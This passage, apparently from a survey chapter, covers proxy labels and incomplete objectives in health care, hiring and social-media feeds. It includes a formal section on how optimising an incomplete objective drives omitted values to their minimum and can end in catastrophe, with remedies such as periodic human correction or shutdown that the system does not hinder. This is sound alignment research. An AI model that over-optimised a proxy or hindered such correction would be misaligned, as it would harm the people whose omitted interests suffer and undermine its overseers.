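| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, which would be a drawback for a programme meant only to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. However, they cite evidence that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical emergencies and do not reduce costs overall, which supports using one of the other two labels. Choosing between those two still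 requires someone to decide what the programme is for.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019, the researchers and the manufacturer planned to put improvements of this kind into a later version, but that plan doesn't show that hospitals now use a corrected score.

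By 2021, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues had worked with dozens of organisations and found wrong targets far more often than models that failed because their training data lacked diversity. Many of the algorithms that insurers and other payers used still predicted cost. A later set of consensus recommendations, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, calls for dataset documentation to highlight labels at high risk of bias, including proxies. It gives cost, used as a proxy for health need, as an example of a derived label.

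Researchers have also looked for ways to choose between labels in advance. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a measure based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on this measure when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was chronic conditions. Such a measure can help rank candidate labels, but people still have to come up with them.

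### Why extra inputs can make a model worse

Sometimes no better label is available, and developers have to train on the proxy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that the usual advice, to include every input that improves the predictions, can then be wrong. Manski (2022) defends that advice in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*. He argues that the more clinicians know about patients, the more finely they can group them and the better they can choose care for each group, so ignoring a predictive fact can only do harm. This argument assumes that the risk estimates are accurate for the outcome that matters, which may not hold when a model learns from a proxy.

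The patients who live near the clinic and those who live far from it illustrate why. Suppose, for any given number of conditions, half of the patients live near and half live far. A model that sees only the number of conditions will predict $1,750 per condition for everyone. It gets every bill wrong, but it ranks patients exactly by illness. If the developers add distance to the clinic, the model gets every bill right, but it now ranks a near patient with four conditions ($8,000) above a far patient with five ($7,500).

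In general, let Y be the quantity people care about, Y′ the proxy on the same scale, and S = Y′ − Y the proxy's error. A model trained on the proxy with inputs X and an extra input Z learns

E[Y′ | X, Z] = E[Y | X, Z] + E[S | X, Z]

The extra input can improve the model's estimate of the real quantity (the first term), but it can also help the model predict the proxy's error (the second term). If the error is noise unrelated to the inputs, the second term is constant and extra inputs help as usual. In the example, once the model has the number of conditions, distance helps it predict only the error.

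Whether an extra input helps overall depends on the balance. If D is the amount by which adding Z changes a prediction, then the theorem that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove can be written as

change in mean squared error = E[D²] − 2E[D·Y]

where the error is measured against Y. The first term is positive whenever the extra input changes any predictions. To make up for it, the changes must tend to go up where the real quantity is higher, and by enough. An input that has a weak relation to need can therefore still do more harm than good.

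An input can also shift a score in the wrong direction. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests there, so this person has probably offended less. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, this person will probably offend less in future too, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests will therefore raise this person's score when it should lower it.

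Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined this with records of 25,918 felony arrests from one American county. Nobody records all offences, so the researchers had to simulate them. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of offending if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record. Including it was better if they assumed that those people offended more, by a large enough margin. It is impossible to tell from the arrest data which assumption is right.

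The health care data made it possible to check the result against illness. Two models were trained to predict future cost from a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. One model used 128 inputs about current health, and the other used 150 inputs that also covered past spending, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the health-only model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

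This result is striking for a model with less information, but the researchers removed spending and demographics together, so the comparison does not show which of them had made the fuller model worse. A developer with these data could also have trained on illness directly. The finding is most useful to people who have no measure of illness, but they cannot run the same test. For them, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a sample that may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare sets of inputs.

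### Whether the target matters more than the inputs

The playbook advises organisations to focus on what a model predicts rather than on its inputs. The care-management study supports this advice. The original model was biased even though it excluded race, and changing what it predicted, but not its inputs, made a large difference. Manski cites the same advice when arguing against removing race from clinical risk scores.

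Inputs still matter a good deal when the label is right. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of diabetes for 18,000 adults in an American health survey, counting people as diabetic if the survey's blood test or a doctor had found the disease. A model that used only age and body mass index underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15% had an actual rate close to 2%. If screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%, relying on this model would mean that nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients had a test they could expect to leave them worse off. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs removed these systematic errors.

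The researchers then trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, which miss people who seldom see a doctor. This model underestimated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race and ethnicity were among its inputs.

Adding race thus corrected the model with the good label but not the one with the biased label. The playbook goes too far only in suggesting that inputs make no difference when the label is biased, because the health-only model did better than the full one on the same biased label. It makes sense to choose the target before the inputs, since data on housing or transport, for instance, might improve a model of medical need but skew a model of cost. Some people also object to using race as an input for reasons other than accuracy, such as the risk of encouraging belief in inherent differences between groups.

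### A correct label recorded under the wrong conditions

Better labels cannot always solve the problem. In 1995 a team that included Rich Caruana trained models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors explained that they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

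Tal (2023) discusses this case in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care, but the records showed deaths under unequal care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It arose even though death was the right kind of outcome to predict and there was no reason to think anyone had miscounted the deaths.

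Suppose that pneumonia kills 15% of asthma patients under ordinary care and 5% in intensive care, and kills 10% of other patients under ordinary care. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care and nobody else does, the recorded death rates are 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the others. A model that fits these records perfectly would predict a lower risk for asthma patients, so a hospital that used it to prioritize admissions would put them last. If they received ordinary care as a result, their death rate would triple to 15%.

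The model estimates E[Y | X], while the doctors need E[Y(c) | X], where Y(c) is the outcome a patient would have under a fixed standard of care c. The two are equal if treatment does not depend on the patient or does not affect the outcome, which is rarely the case in medicine. A hospital can replace a cost label with a record of illness, but it has no record of how its intensive-care patients would have done on an ordinary ward.

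Tal looks to metrology, the science of measurement, for a remedy. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside influences, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from those ideal conditions and include the uncertainty when they state its accuracy. Developers could likewise judge a medical model against the quantity doctors want to know, allowing for differences in treatment.

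This will be harder for hospitals than for physicists, who can vary the conditions inside a clock and measure the effect. Hospitals cannot ethically withhold intensive care from asthma patients as an experiment, so an estimate has to rely on assumptions about why doctors treated patients differently. Guerdan and colleagues explain that standard statistical corrections cannot fully remove the bias if doctors acted on signs that affect survival but are missing from the records.

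A similar problem could have affected the care-management study, because the programme might have improved the health of the high-scoring patients it accepted and so distorted the comparison between scores and illness. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect.

### Goals that the label leaves out

Omitted payoffs bias occurs when a label is accurate and refers to the right conditions but covers only some of what decision-makers care about. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test as one way to look for it. A team imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly, then asks what concerns remain. The test needs no data, so a team can use it before building anything. It also exposes some wrong labels. For example, a doctor with a perfect forecast of patients' bills for next year would still worry about sick patients who don't seek care.

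Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a decision made with perfect predictions. In an imaginary city, 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have court dates, and missing one can lead to arrest and jail. A programme has $10,000 to spend on rides and knows each person's exact chance of appearing without one. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. If the programme maximises appearances, it gets 730 more people to court, and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives half of the rides to Black residents, the increase falls to 710.

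When the researchers asked 144 Americans to make a choice of this kind, only 19% preferred the option with the most court appearances. More accurate predictions could not have settled the disagreement, because it was about how to weigh 20 court appearances against a more equal distribution of help. Staff who see only the predicted chance of appearing can still consider distribution when they hand out rides. If software chooses whatever maximises appearances, distribution won't affect the choice unless somebody adds it to the objective.

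## Working out what optimisation does to whatever the objective omits

A system that keeps optimising an objective will tend to reduce an attribute the objective omits if that attribute draws on the same money, space or attention as the attributes the objective includes. The size of the reduction depends on what limits the system and on how much the omitted attribute competes with the included ones.

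### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem in a simple mathematical model. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people value. Their utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ, and all the attributes share a resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so raising any of them uses up some of the limit, and they cannot all be high at once.

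The system's objective, called the proxy utility, depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of them. The system changes the world gradually, never exceeding the resource limit, and raises the objective as high as possible. In the model, measurements are accurate and the objective counts only things that people value.

Under Theorem 1, if a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective. That would improve the objective, so the state could not have been final.

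Even so, people may not be worse off, because the minimum may be tolerable or the gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which utility has to fall. For every level of utility u, the set of states that respect the resource limit and provide at least u must be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for every u (however low), every incomplete objective and every omitted attribute, there is some minimum for that attribute low enough that optimisation brings utility down to u or below. This is not guaranteed if the condition fails.

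The proof uses the same trade as before. Because the set is compact, the objective reaches a maximum at some state in it. From that state, the system can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise one that the objective includes. This raises the objective above its maximum in the set, so a system that maximises it must end up outside, where utility is below u. The omitted attribute's minimum has to be low enough to leave room for this step. For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take a case in which some attribute can change forever while utility stays at u or above, then construct an incomplete objective and a path that keeps returning to those acceptable states.

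Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or roughly the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both utility and cost, and another unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount.

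### A feed with four attributes

Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

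Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the feed starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed might.

| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation raises total utility at first, because the starting feed uses only 90 of the 100 units and a unit of resource adds twice as much utility through revenue as through diversity. Total utility peaks at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal. After that, the objective keeps rising while total utility falls. The trade-off is worst at the end, when raising the objective by about 1%, from 14 to 14.1, lowers total utility by almost 2 units. A team that watched only the objective would see steady progress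 throughout. If it had stopped at 94% of the objective's maximum, its users would have been no worse off than at the start.

A fall from 18 to 14.1 is bad but not catastrophic, and lower minimums alone would not make it worse. Under this limit, a negative attribute also uses up resources because its square is positive, so the system would stop at zero. The loss could be unlimited only if the minimums were much lower and reducing an attribute kept freeing resources under the limit.

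For example, suppose utility is √r + w, where r is revenue and w is well-being, r + w can be at most 10, and the objective counts only r. If well-being cannot go below zero, the system ends with r = 10 and a utility of about 3. If well-being can fall to −90, revenue reaches 100 and utility is −80. If well-being can fall to −9,990, revenue reaches 10,000 and utility is −9,890. The theorem is therefore most worrying for systems that can do a lot of damage. Software that can only reorder posts can do less damage than an agent that can spend money and write code.

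*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids this and still produces something valuable, much like stopping the feed at (5, 5, 5, 5). Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

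### Holding attributes constant or changing the objective

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose forbidding the system to change the omitted attributes. If diversity and well-being stay at 6, the feed can still use its 10 spare units to raise revenue and quality to 3.7 each, for a total of 19.5. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain. But designers have to protect attributes that they may have left out because they could not measure them or did not think of them. Some researchers instead try to limit how much the system changes the world as a whole, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do robustly.

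Another remedy is to let people replace the objective, or turn the system off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a wasteful system could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. In the worst case, the best choice is to turn it off immediately. An efficient system lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so improves the objective. With such a system, people can choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivity as the objective, and small improvements in that objective will also improve total utility. For a feed at (7, 7, 1, 1), this means switching the objective to diversity and well-being.

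The guarantee holds only near the current state, so people have to update the objective before the system has moved far, and the system must not hinder them. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when every change is reversible. If the two remedies can be combined, so that at each step the objective contains the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one while everything else stays constant, the model even reaches the best state.

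These remedies require someone to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those the objective omits. They suit a company that knows about well-being but cannot fit everything into one formula, and they offer little help with an attribute that nobody has identified.

A more basic objection is that real attributes need not compete. The proofs assume that lowering any omitted attribute frees resources the objective can use. But a hostile community may drive away users and advertisers, in which case protecting well-being helps a system maximise revenue. The Alignment Newsletter explicitly lists the assumption among its conditions for harm: the resources needed to raise one attribute must not depend on the level of the others.

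The objection is a good one, but it limits the damage rather than removing it. A revenue-maximising feed would keep well-being at the level best for revenue, which may be well below the level best for the community. Researchers have to measure how closely the two levels agree in a real feed.

### What feed rankers predict and weight

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its For You feed. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with the May version, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds others from across the network. A neural network then uses the user's past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, sharing, opening a photo or lingering on the post. The other four are marking the post as not interesting, muting or blocking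 its author, and reporting it. The score is

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting.

On 13 August 2026, X added the working weights. Copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and only these two actions count. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link scores 0.14. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a copied link scores 0.24, so it ranks higher even though it would get fewer likes.

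Such weights change over time. In 2023, Twitter counted a reply 27 times as much as a retweet, and 75 times as much if the tweet's author answered it, according to Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* Published code may also differ from what the company runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to let outside reviewers check that the two match.

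The list of actions reveals more than the weights. Each action involves one viewer and one post, and none records whether the viewer was glad to have seen the post or how it affected anyone else. Copying a link to warn friends about a nasty post counts the same as copying it out of admiration.

Users can object through the negative actions. Twitter's 2023 formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes this as a good thing because it lets people improve their own feeds with a little effort. However, when a user marks a post as not interesting, the system does not receive the reason.

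Diversity is also hard to represent, because X's network scores each post without access to the other candidates. The score therefore cannot reflect the feed as a whole. A later step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, but it would not affect ten angry posts by ten different people.

Researchers have to ask users whether they want what such a formula selects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Milli and colleagues in which Twitter users reported feeling angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets recommended to them. It also cites evidence that sensational, moralising and toxic posts, and posts hostile to the other side, attract more engagement. For toxic posts, a field experiment supports a causal link. A post can therefore score well while making its readers feel worse. People angered by a tweet may still want to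 have seen it, since they may want to know about upsetting events, but an objective made of clicks and shares cannot distinguish them from people who would rather have missed it.

People's choices also depend on what the screen shows them. Wu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond Likes*, asked participants to select comments and varied the scores displayed beside them. When the screen showed only popularity, 50.9% of selections went to the comment that a language model had rated as more constructive. When it also showed the model's rating, the share was 68.5%. The study used a controlled interface, not a live feed, and the researchers had written the scoring rules. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat clicks as a record of fixed preferences.

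### Bridging-based ranking

Engagement formulas omit whether a post appeals across a social divide. Bridging-based ranking adds this by favouring posts valued by groups that usually disagree. An ordinary sum or average cannot do this. If Republicans rate a post 5 out of 5 and Democrats rate it 1, the average is 3, the same as for a post that both rate 3. A bridging score can instead use the lower of the two ratings, which gives 1 for the divisive post and 3 for the other. Huang and colleagues used a similar idea for their chatbot rules, multiplying two groups' rates of agreement, as does X's Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts.

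The method requires a platform to know, or guess, which groups people belong to and what each group would think. Stray and colleagues tried two substitutes for asking the groups. One was text classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other was a language model that estimated how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post counted as bridging if the model rated it at least 3 out of 5 for both.

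### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankers on real feeds from September 2024 to February 2025, before and after the American presidential election. They chose three through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. The 9,386 participants had installed a browser extension that intercepted the first few dozen posts in their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, sent the text to the researchers' server and displayed the feed that came back. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the rankers or to a control group. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back unchanged, so the delay could not explain any difference between the groups.

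The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. The polarisation and experience columns are in standard deviations, and the last two are in minutes a day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it does | Polarisation | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that Jigsaw's classifiers rate as bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
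| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
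| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |

Affective polarisation is the difference between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. The researchers measured it by asking participants to rate both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and to say how comfortable they would be having friends from each. With all five rankers combined, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between the two parties' ratings shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of around 40. This change is small, but it equals roughly two and a half years of the long-term increase in affective polarisation in the United States.

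The evidence for this effect is decent but not overwhelming. All five estimates are in the same direction, but they share a control group, so they are not independent. The researchers also planned to examine ten outcomes. If the rankers had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 40%. However, four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation, so it was not an arbitrary pick.

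There was no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports it. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Stray and colleagues do report a small rise in general trust in other people.

In the study's combined results for all rankers, active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. Participants spent only about 3 minutes a day on X in the browser, so the increase is around a tenth. But these totals are almost identical to the study's figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone, and the five separate estimates for X average only 0.13 minutes. The increase across all five is probably smaller than 0.32 minutes, and Diverse Approval clearly reduced time on X.

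Participants also reported a worse experience. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that news can be depressing, that having one's assumptions contradicted is unpleasant, and that the rankers may have removed posts people valued. The removal of posts cannot explain the result for Add News, which removed none.

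The experiment covered only desktop browsers, but most social media use happens on phones, so participants still saw ordinary feeds for much of the day. This probably made the effects smaller. Of the 9,386 participants, 3,739 answered the final survey, though response rates to the follow-up surveys were similar in every group.

The study also could not show what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed and authors adapt. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the benefit, because users would share calmer posts and authors would write more constructively. Adaptation could also weaken the benefit, since authors might learn to satisfy the classifier without being any more constructive. The researchers had to drop Jigsaw's classifier for nuance because it mostly picked up the length of a comment, so a platform that rewarded its score would have encouraged longer comments.

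### Earlier experiments on feeds

Before this study, researchers working with Meta had altered Facebook and Instagram feeds by restoring chronological order, removing reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources and removing political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. Another experiment switched X users between the chronological and algorithmic feeds, and affective polarisation did not change there either.

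Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, found an effect on X. They used a browser extension to move down posts expressing hostility between parties, and within ten days the difference in warmth had shrunk by 2.1 points. Stray and colleagues found a similar change over six months, on three platforms and with different rankers.

The model of incomplete objectives suggests one explanation for the contrast. A chronological feed removes the engagement objective but does not select for anything the objective omitted. Piccardi and colleagues and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team both scored posts on a new attribute and used the scores to rank or select them. This explanation fits the chronological feeds best, because cutting posts from like-minded sources also selects for something and yet had no effect. A less precise experiment could also easily miss an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations,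 so the earlier null results may not conflict with the later findings.

### What happens when a ranker gains an attribute

Most of the rankers increased active time on X. If the feed had already made active time as high as possible, any change to the ranking should have reduced it. In terms of the four-attribute example, the feed may have been more like (3, 3, 6, 6), with unused resources, than like a point on the limit, where attributes compete. Another possibility is that X does not try to maximise time, since its formula weights many other actions. Facebook looks more like a feed at its limit, because four of the five rankers reduced time there. A company cannot assume either that adding a social goal will reduce engagement or that it will not.

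Adding one attribute to the objective does not protect those still omitted. If the designers in the example add diversity, the feed ends at (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0). Total utility is 17.3, above the 14.1 of the original objective but below the 18 at the start, because the system now reduces well-being to zero.

The Challenging Stereotypes ranker is a milder, real example. Its designers wanted to reduce polarisation, and it did not take account of whether users found their time worthwhile. Participants assigned to it liked, shared and otherwise reacted to posts about 0.6 more times a day than the control group, but they reported a worse experience. A platform that judged the ranker by engagement would have counted it as a success, because the worse experience showed up only in the survey.

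## Finding the people whose outcomes were never observed

A platform can survey its users about any feed it shows them, but an employer has no comparable way to find out how rejected applicants would have done the job. Its records contain selective labels, meaning outcomes only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which introduced the term, uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them, and those released are not a random sample.

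### How much the records leave open

For applicants with the same record x, let I = 1 if the firm interviews a person, and let Y = 1 if an interview would lead to that person taking the job. Then

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(I = 1 | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, I = 1) + P(I = 0 | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, I = 0)

The firm can count everything here except the last factor, the success rate of the people it did not interview. Suppose it interviews 5% of applicants and hires 10% of those. If none of the people it did not interview would have succeeded, the overall rate is 0.5%, and if all of them would have, it is 95.5%. Both extremes are implausible, but the firm can't narrow the range without assuming something about the people it did not interview.

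Developers who train a model only on interviewed applicants assume, often without noticing, that people with the same record would have done equally well whether or not they got an interview. Some hiring software instead predicts whether a recruiter would grant an interview, or counts everyone without an interview as a failure. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) reject both approaches because a recruiter's decision doesn't show whether that decision was good.

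The omission can also perpetuate itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a decision-maker applies a model, observes outcomes only for the people it accepts, and then updates the model. If the first model rejects every applicant who learned to program without a degree, later models will have no examples of such applicants succeeding.

Old records can settle some disagreements between an algorithm and people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved an application that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment records showed which decision was right. If the officer had refused one that the algorithm would have approved, there was no loan to check. Similarly, an employer can use past interviews to test an algorithm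 that is stricter than its recruiters, but not one meant to find good candidates they missed.

A randomised trial solves part of this problem, as D'Amour explains in a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a firm randomly sends half of its applications to recruiters who see an algorithm's advice and half to recruiters who do not. On average, both halves contain the same number of good applicants. If the advised recruiters accept 20 more good applicants, they must also have rejected 20 fewer, even though nobody can tell which rejected applicants were good. The trial can therefore compare the two groups of recruiters, but it gives only a range for how well the algorithm would do if it decided alone. That range widens with the number of applicants the algorithm would accept but the recruiters rejected.

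### Counting outcomes by group and route

An investigator can look for this gap by counting how many people reached each stage, broken down by group and route of entry. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so a firm can calculate them for all its applicants. It can't calculate what share of each group's capable applicants it selected, because it doesn't know which applicants were capable.

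The table gives invented counts for one employer.

| Route and background | Applied | Removed by filters | Interviewed | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee referral, degree | 500 | 0 | 200 | 30 |
| Online, degree | 6,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Online, no degree | 2,000 | 1,900 | 5 | 0 |

A model trained on these 505 interviews would probably give applicants without a degree a score near zero. But even if 45% of such applicants would have succeeded, all five interviewed would fail 5% of the time. The low score therefore reflects a lack of evidence more than evidence of low ability. For online applicants with a degree, 30 hires from 300 interviews suggest a true rate between roughly 7% and 14%. Scores alone don't show this difference in certainty, so the investigator should ask for the number of similar past cases, or a confidence interval, next to each score.

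Splitting by route matters too, because a single hiring rate of 12% for interviewed applicants with a degree would hide that the firm hired 15% of those who were referred and 10% of the others. The count also has to start from all applications received, because the model's input file leaves out the 2,900 people whom the filters removed, 1,900 of whom had no degree.

Real counts can be just as small. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, Black and Hispanic people sent 13% of the applications but made up less than 5% of hires, which works out to fewer than 30 people in over three years.

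### Choosing interviews in order to learn

That company, a Fortune 500 firm, received 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analytics between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their details, and 10% of the interviews they granted led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained two models on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an interview would lead to a hire. They then worked out whom each model would have picked from the 39,947 applicants of 2018 and early 2019.

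The first used supervised learning, the standard approach, and ranked applicants by their predicted chance of success. The second used an upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score(x) = predicted chance(x) + α · B(x)

B(x) is large for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data, and α sets how much weight it has in the score. With α at 1.96, as in the study, the score is roughly the upper bound of a 95% confidence interval.

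Suppose the firm has one interview slot and two candidates. Ana resembles 400 people it has interviewed before, of whom it hired 48, or 12%. Ben resembles only 25, of whom it hired two, or 8%. If the bonus is 1.96 standard errors, Ana scores 12 + 3.2 = 15.2% and Ben scores 8 + 10.6 = 18.6%. Supervised learning picks Ana, and the exploration rule picks Ben.

If the firm then interviews 75 more people like Ben and hires six of them, their rate stays at 8%, but the bonus halves and their score falls to 13.3%, so the rule favours people like Ana again. If the firm instead hires 13 of the 75, the rate rises to 15%, and supervised learning would favour people like Ben as well. A firm that had used supervised learning from the start would have had no reason to hold those 75 interviews.

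The table compares the firm's own recruiters with the two models, which selected the same number of people.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploration rule | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

At these rates, the firm would need 1,000 interviews to make 100 hires if its recruiters chose the applicants, about 310 if it used supervised learning, and about 370 if it used exploration. The two models are similarly efficient, but exploration selects nearly six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews as supervised learning does.

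Nobody had instructed it to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them and partly because of other differences in their records. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, their share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the hiring rate dropped a little. The share of Asian applicants rose from 43% to 63%. They had received small bonuses because being Asian was common in the data, and once race was removed, their less common education and work histories counted for more.

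The researchers also tried supervised learning with a quota that matched the mix of applicants in every batch of 100. This model's hiring rate was only about 10%. They attribute this to the rigid timing, which forced the model to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however strong the candidates were. This is a good argument against quotas over short periods, but a quota over a whole year might do better.

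### Estimating outcomes for people without an interview

Unlike the recruiters' 10%, which is a count, the models' 32% and 27% are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the people the models picked. Li and colleagues handled the missing outcomes in three ways.

They first looked only at applicants who had been interviewed. They built a model of the recruiters' preferences, ranked these applicants using both that model and the exploration rule, and compared the applicants whom only one method placed in the top half. The firm had hired 6% of those favoured only by the recruiter model and 17% of those favoured only by the exploration rule. But this comparison could be unfair to recruiters, whose most useful work may have been rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview stage.

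The second method, inverse propensity weighting, covers all applicants and produced the rates in the table. If recruiters interview one in 20 applicants of a certain kind, each of those they interview stands in for 20. With M = 1 for applicants whom the model selects, and equal numbers of interviews, the estimate is

E[Y | M = 1] = E[M · Y / P(I = 1 | x) | I = 1]

This requires that everyone the model selects had some chance of an interview. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that this often fails, because decision-makers are also trying to predict the outcome and may always reject some kinds of cases. Li and colleagues found no applicant selected by the model whose estimated chance of an interview was at or near zero.

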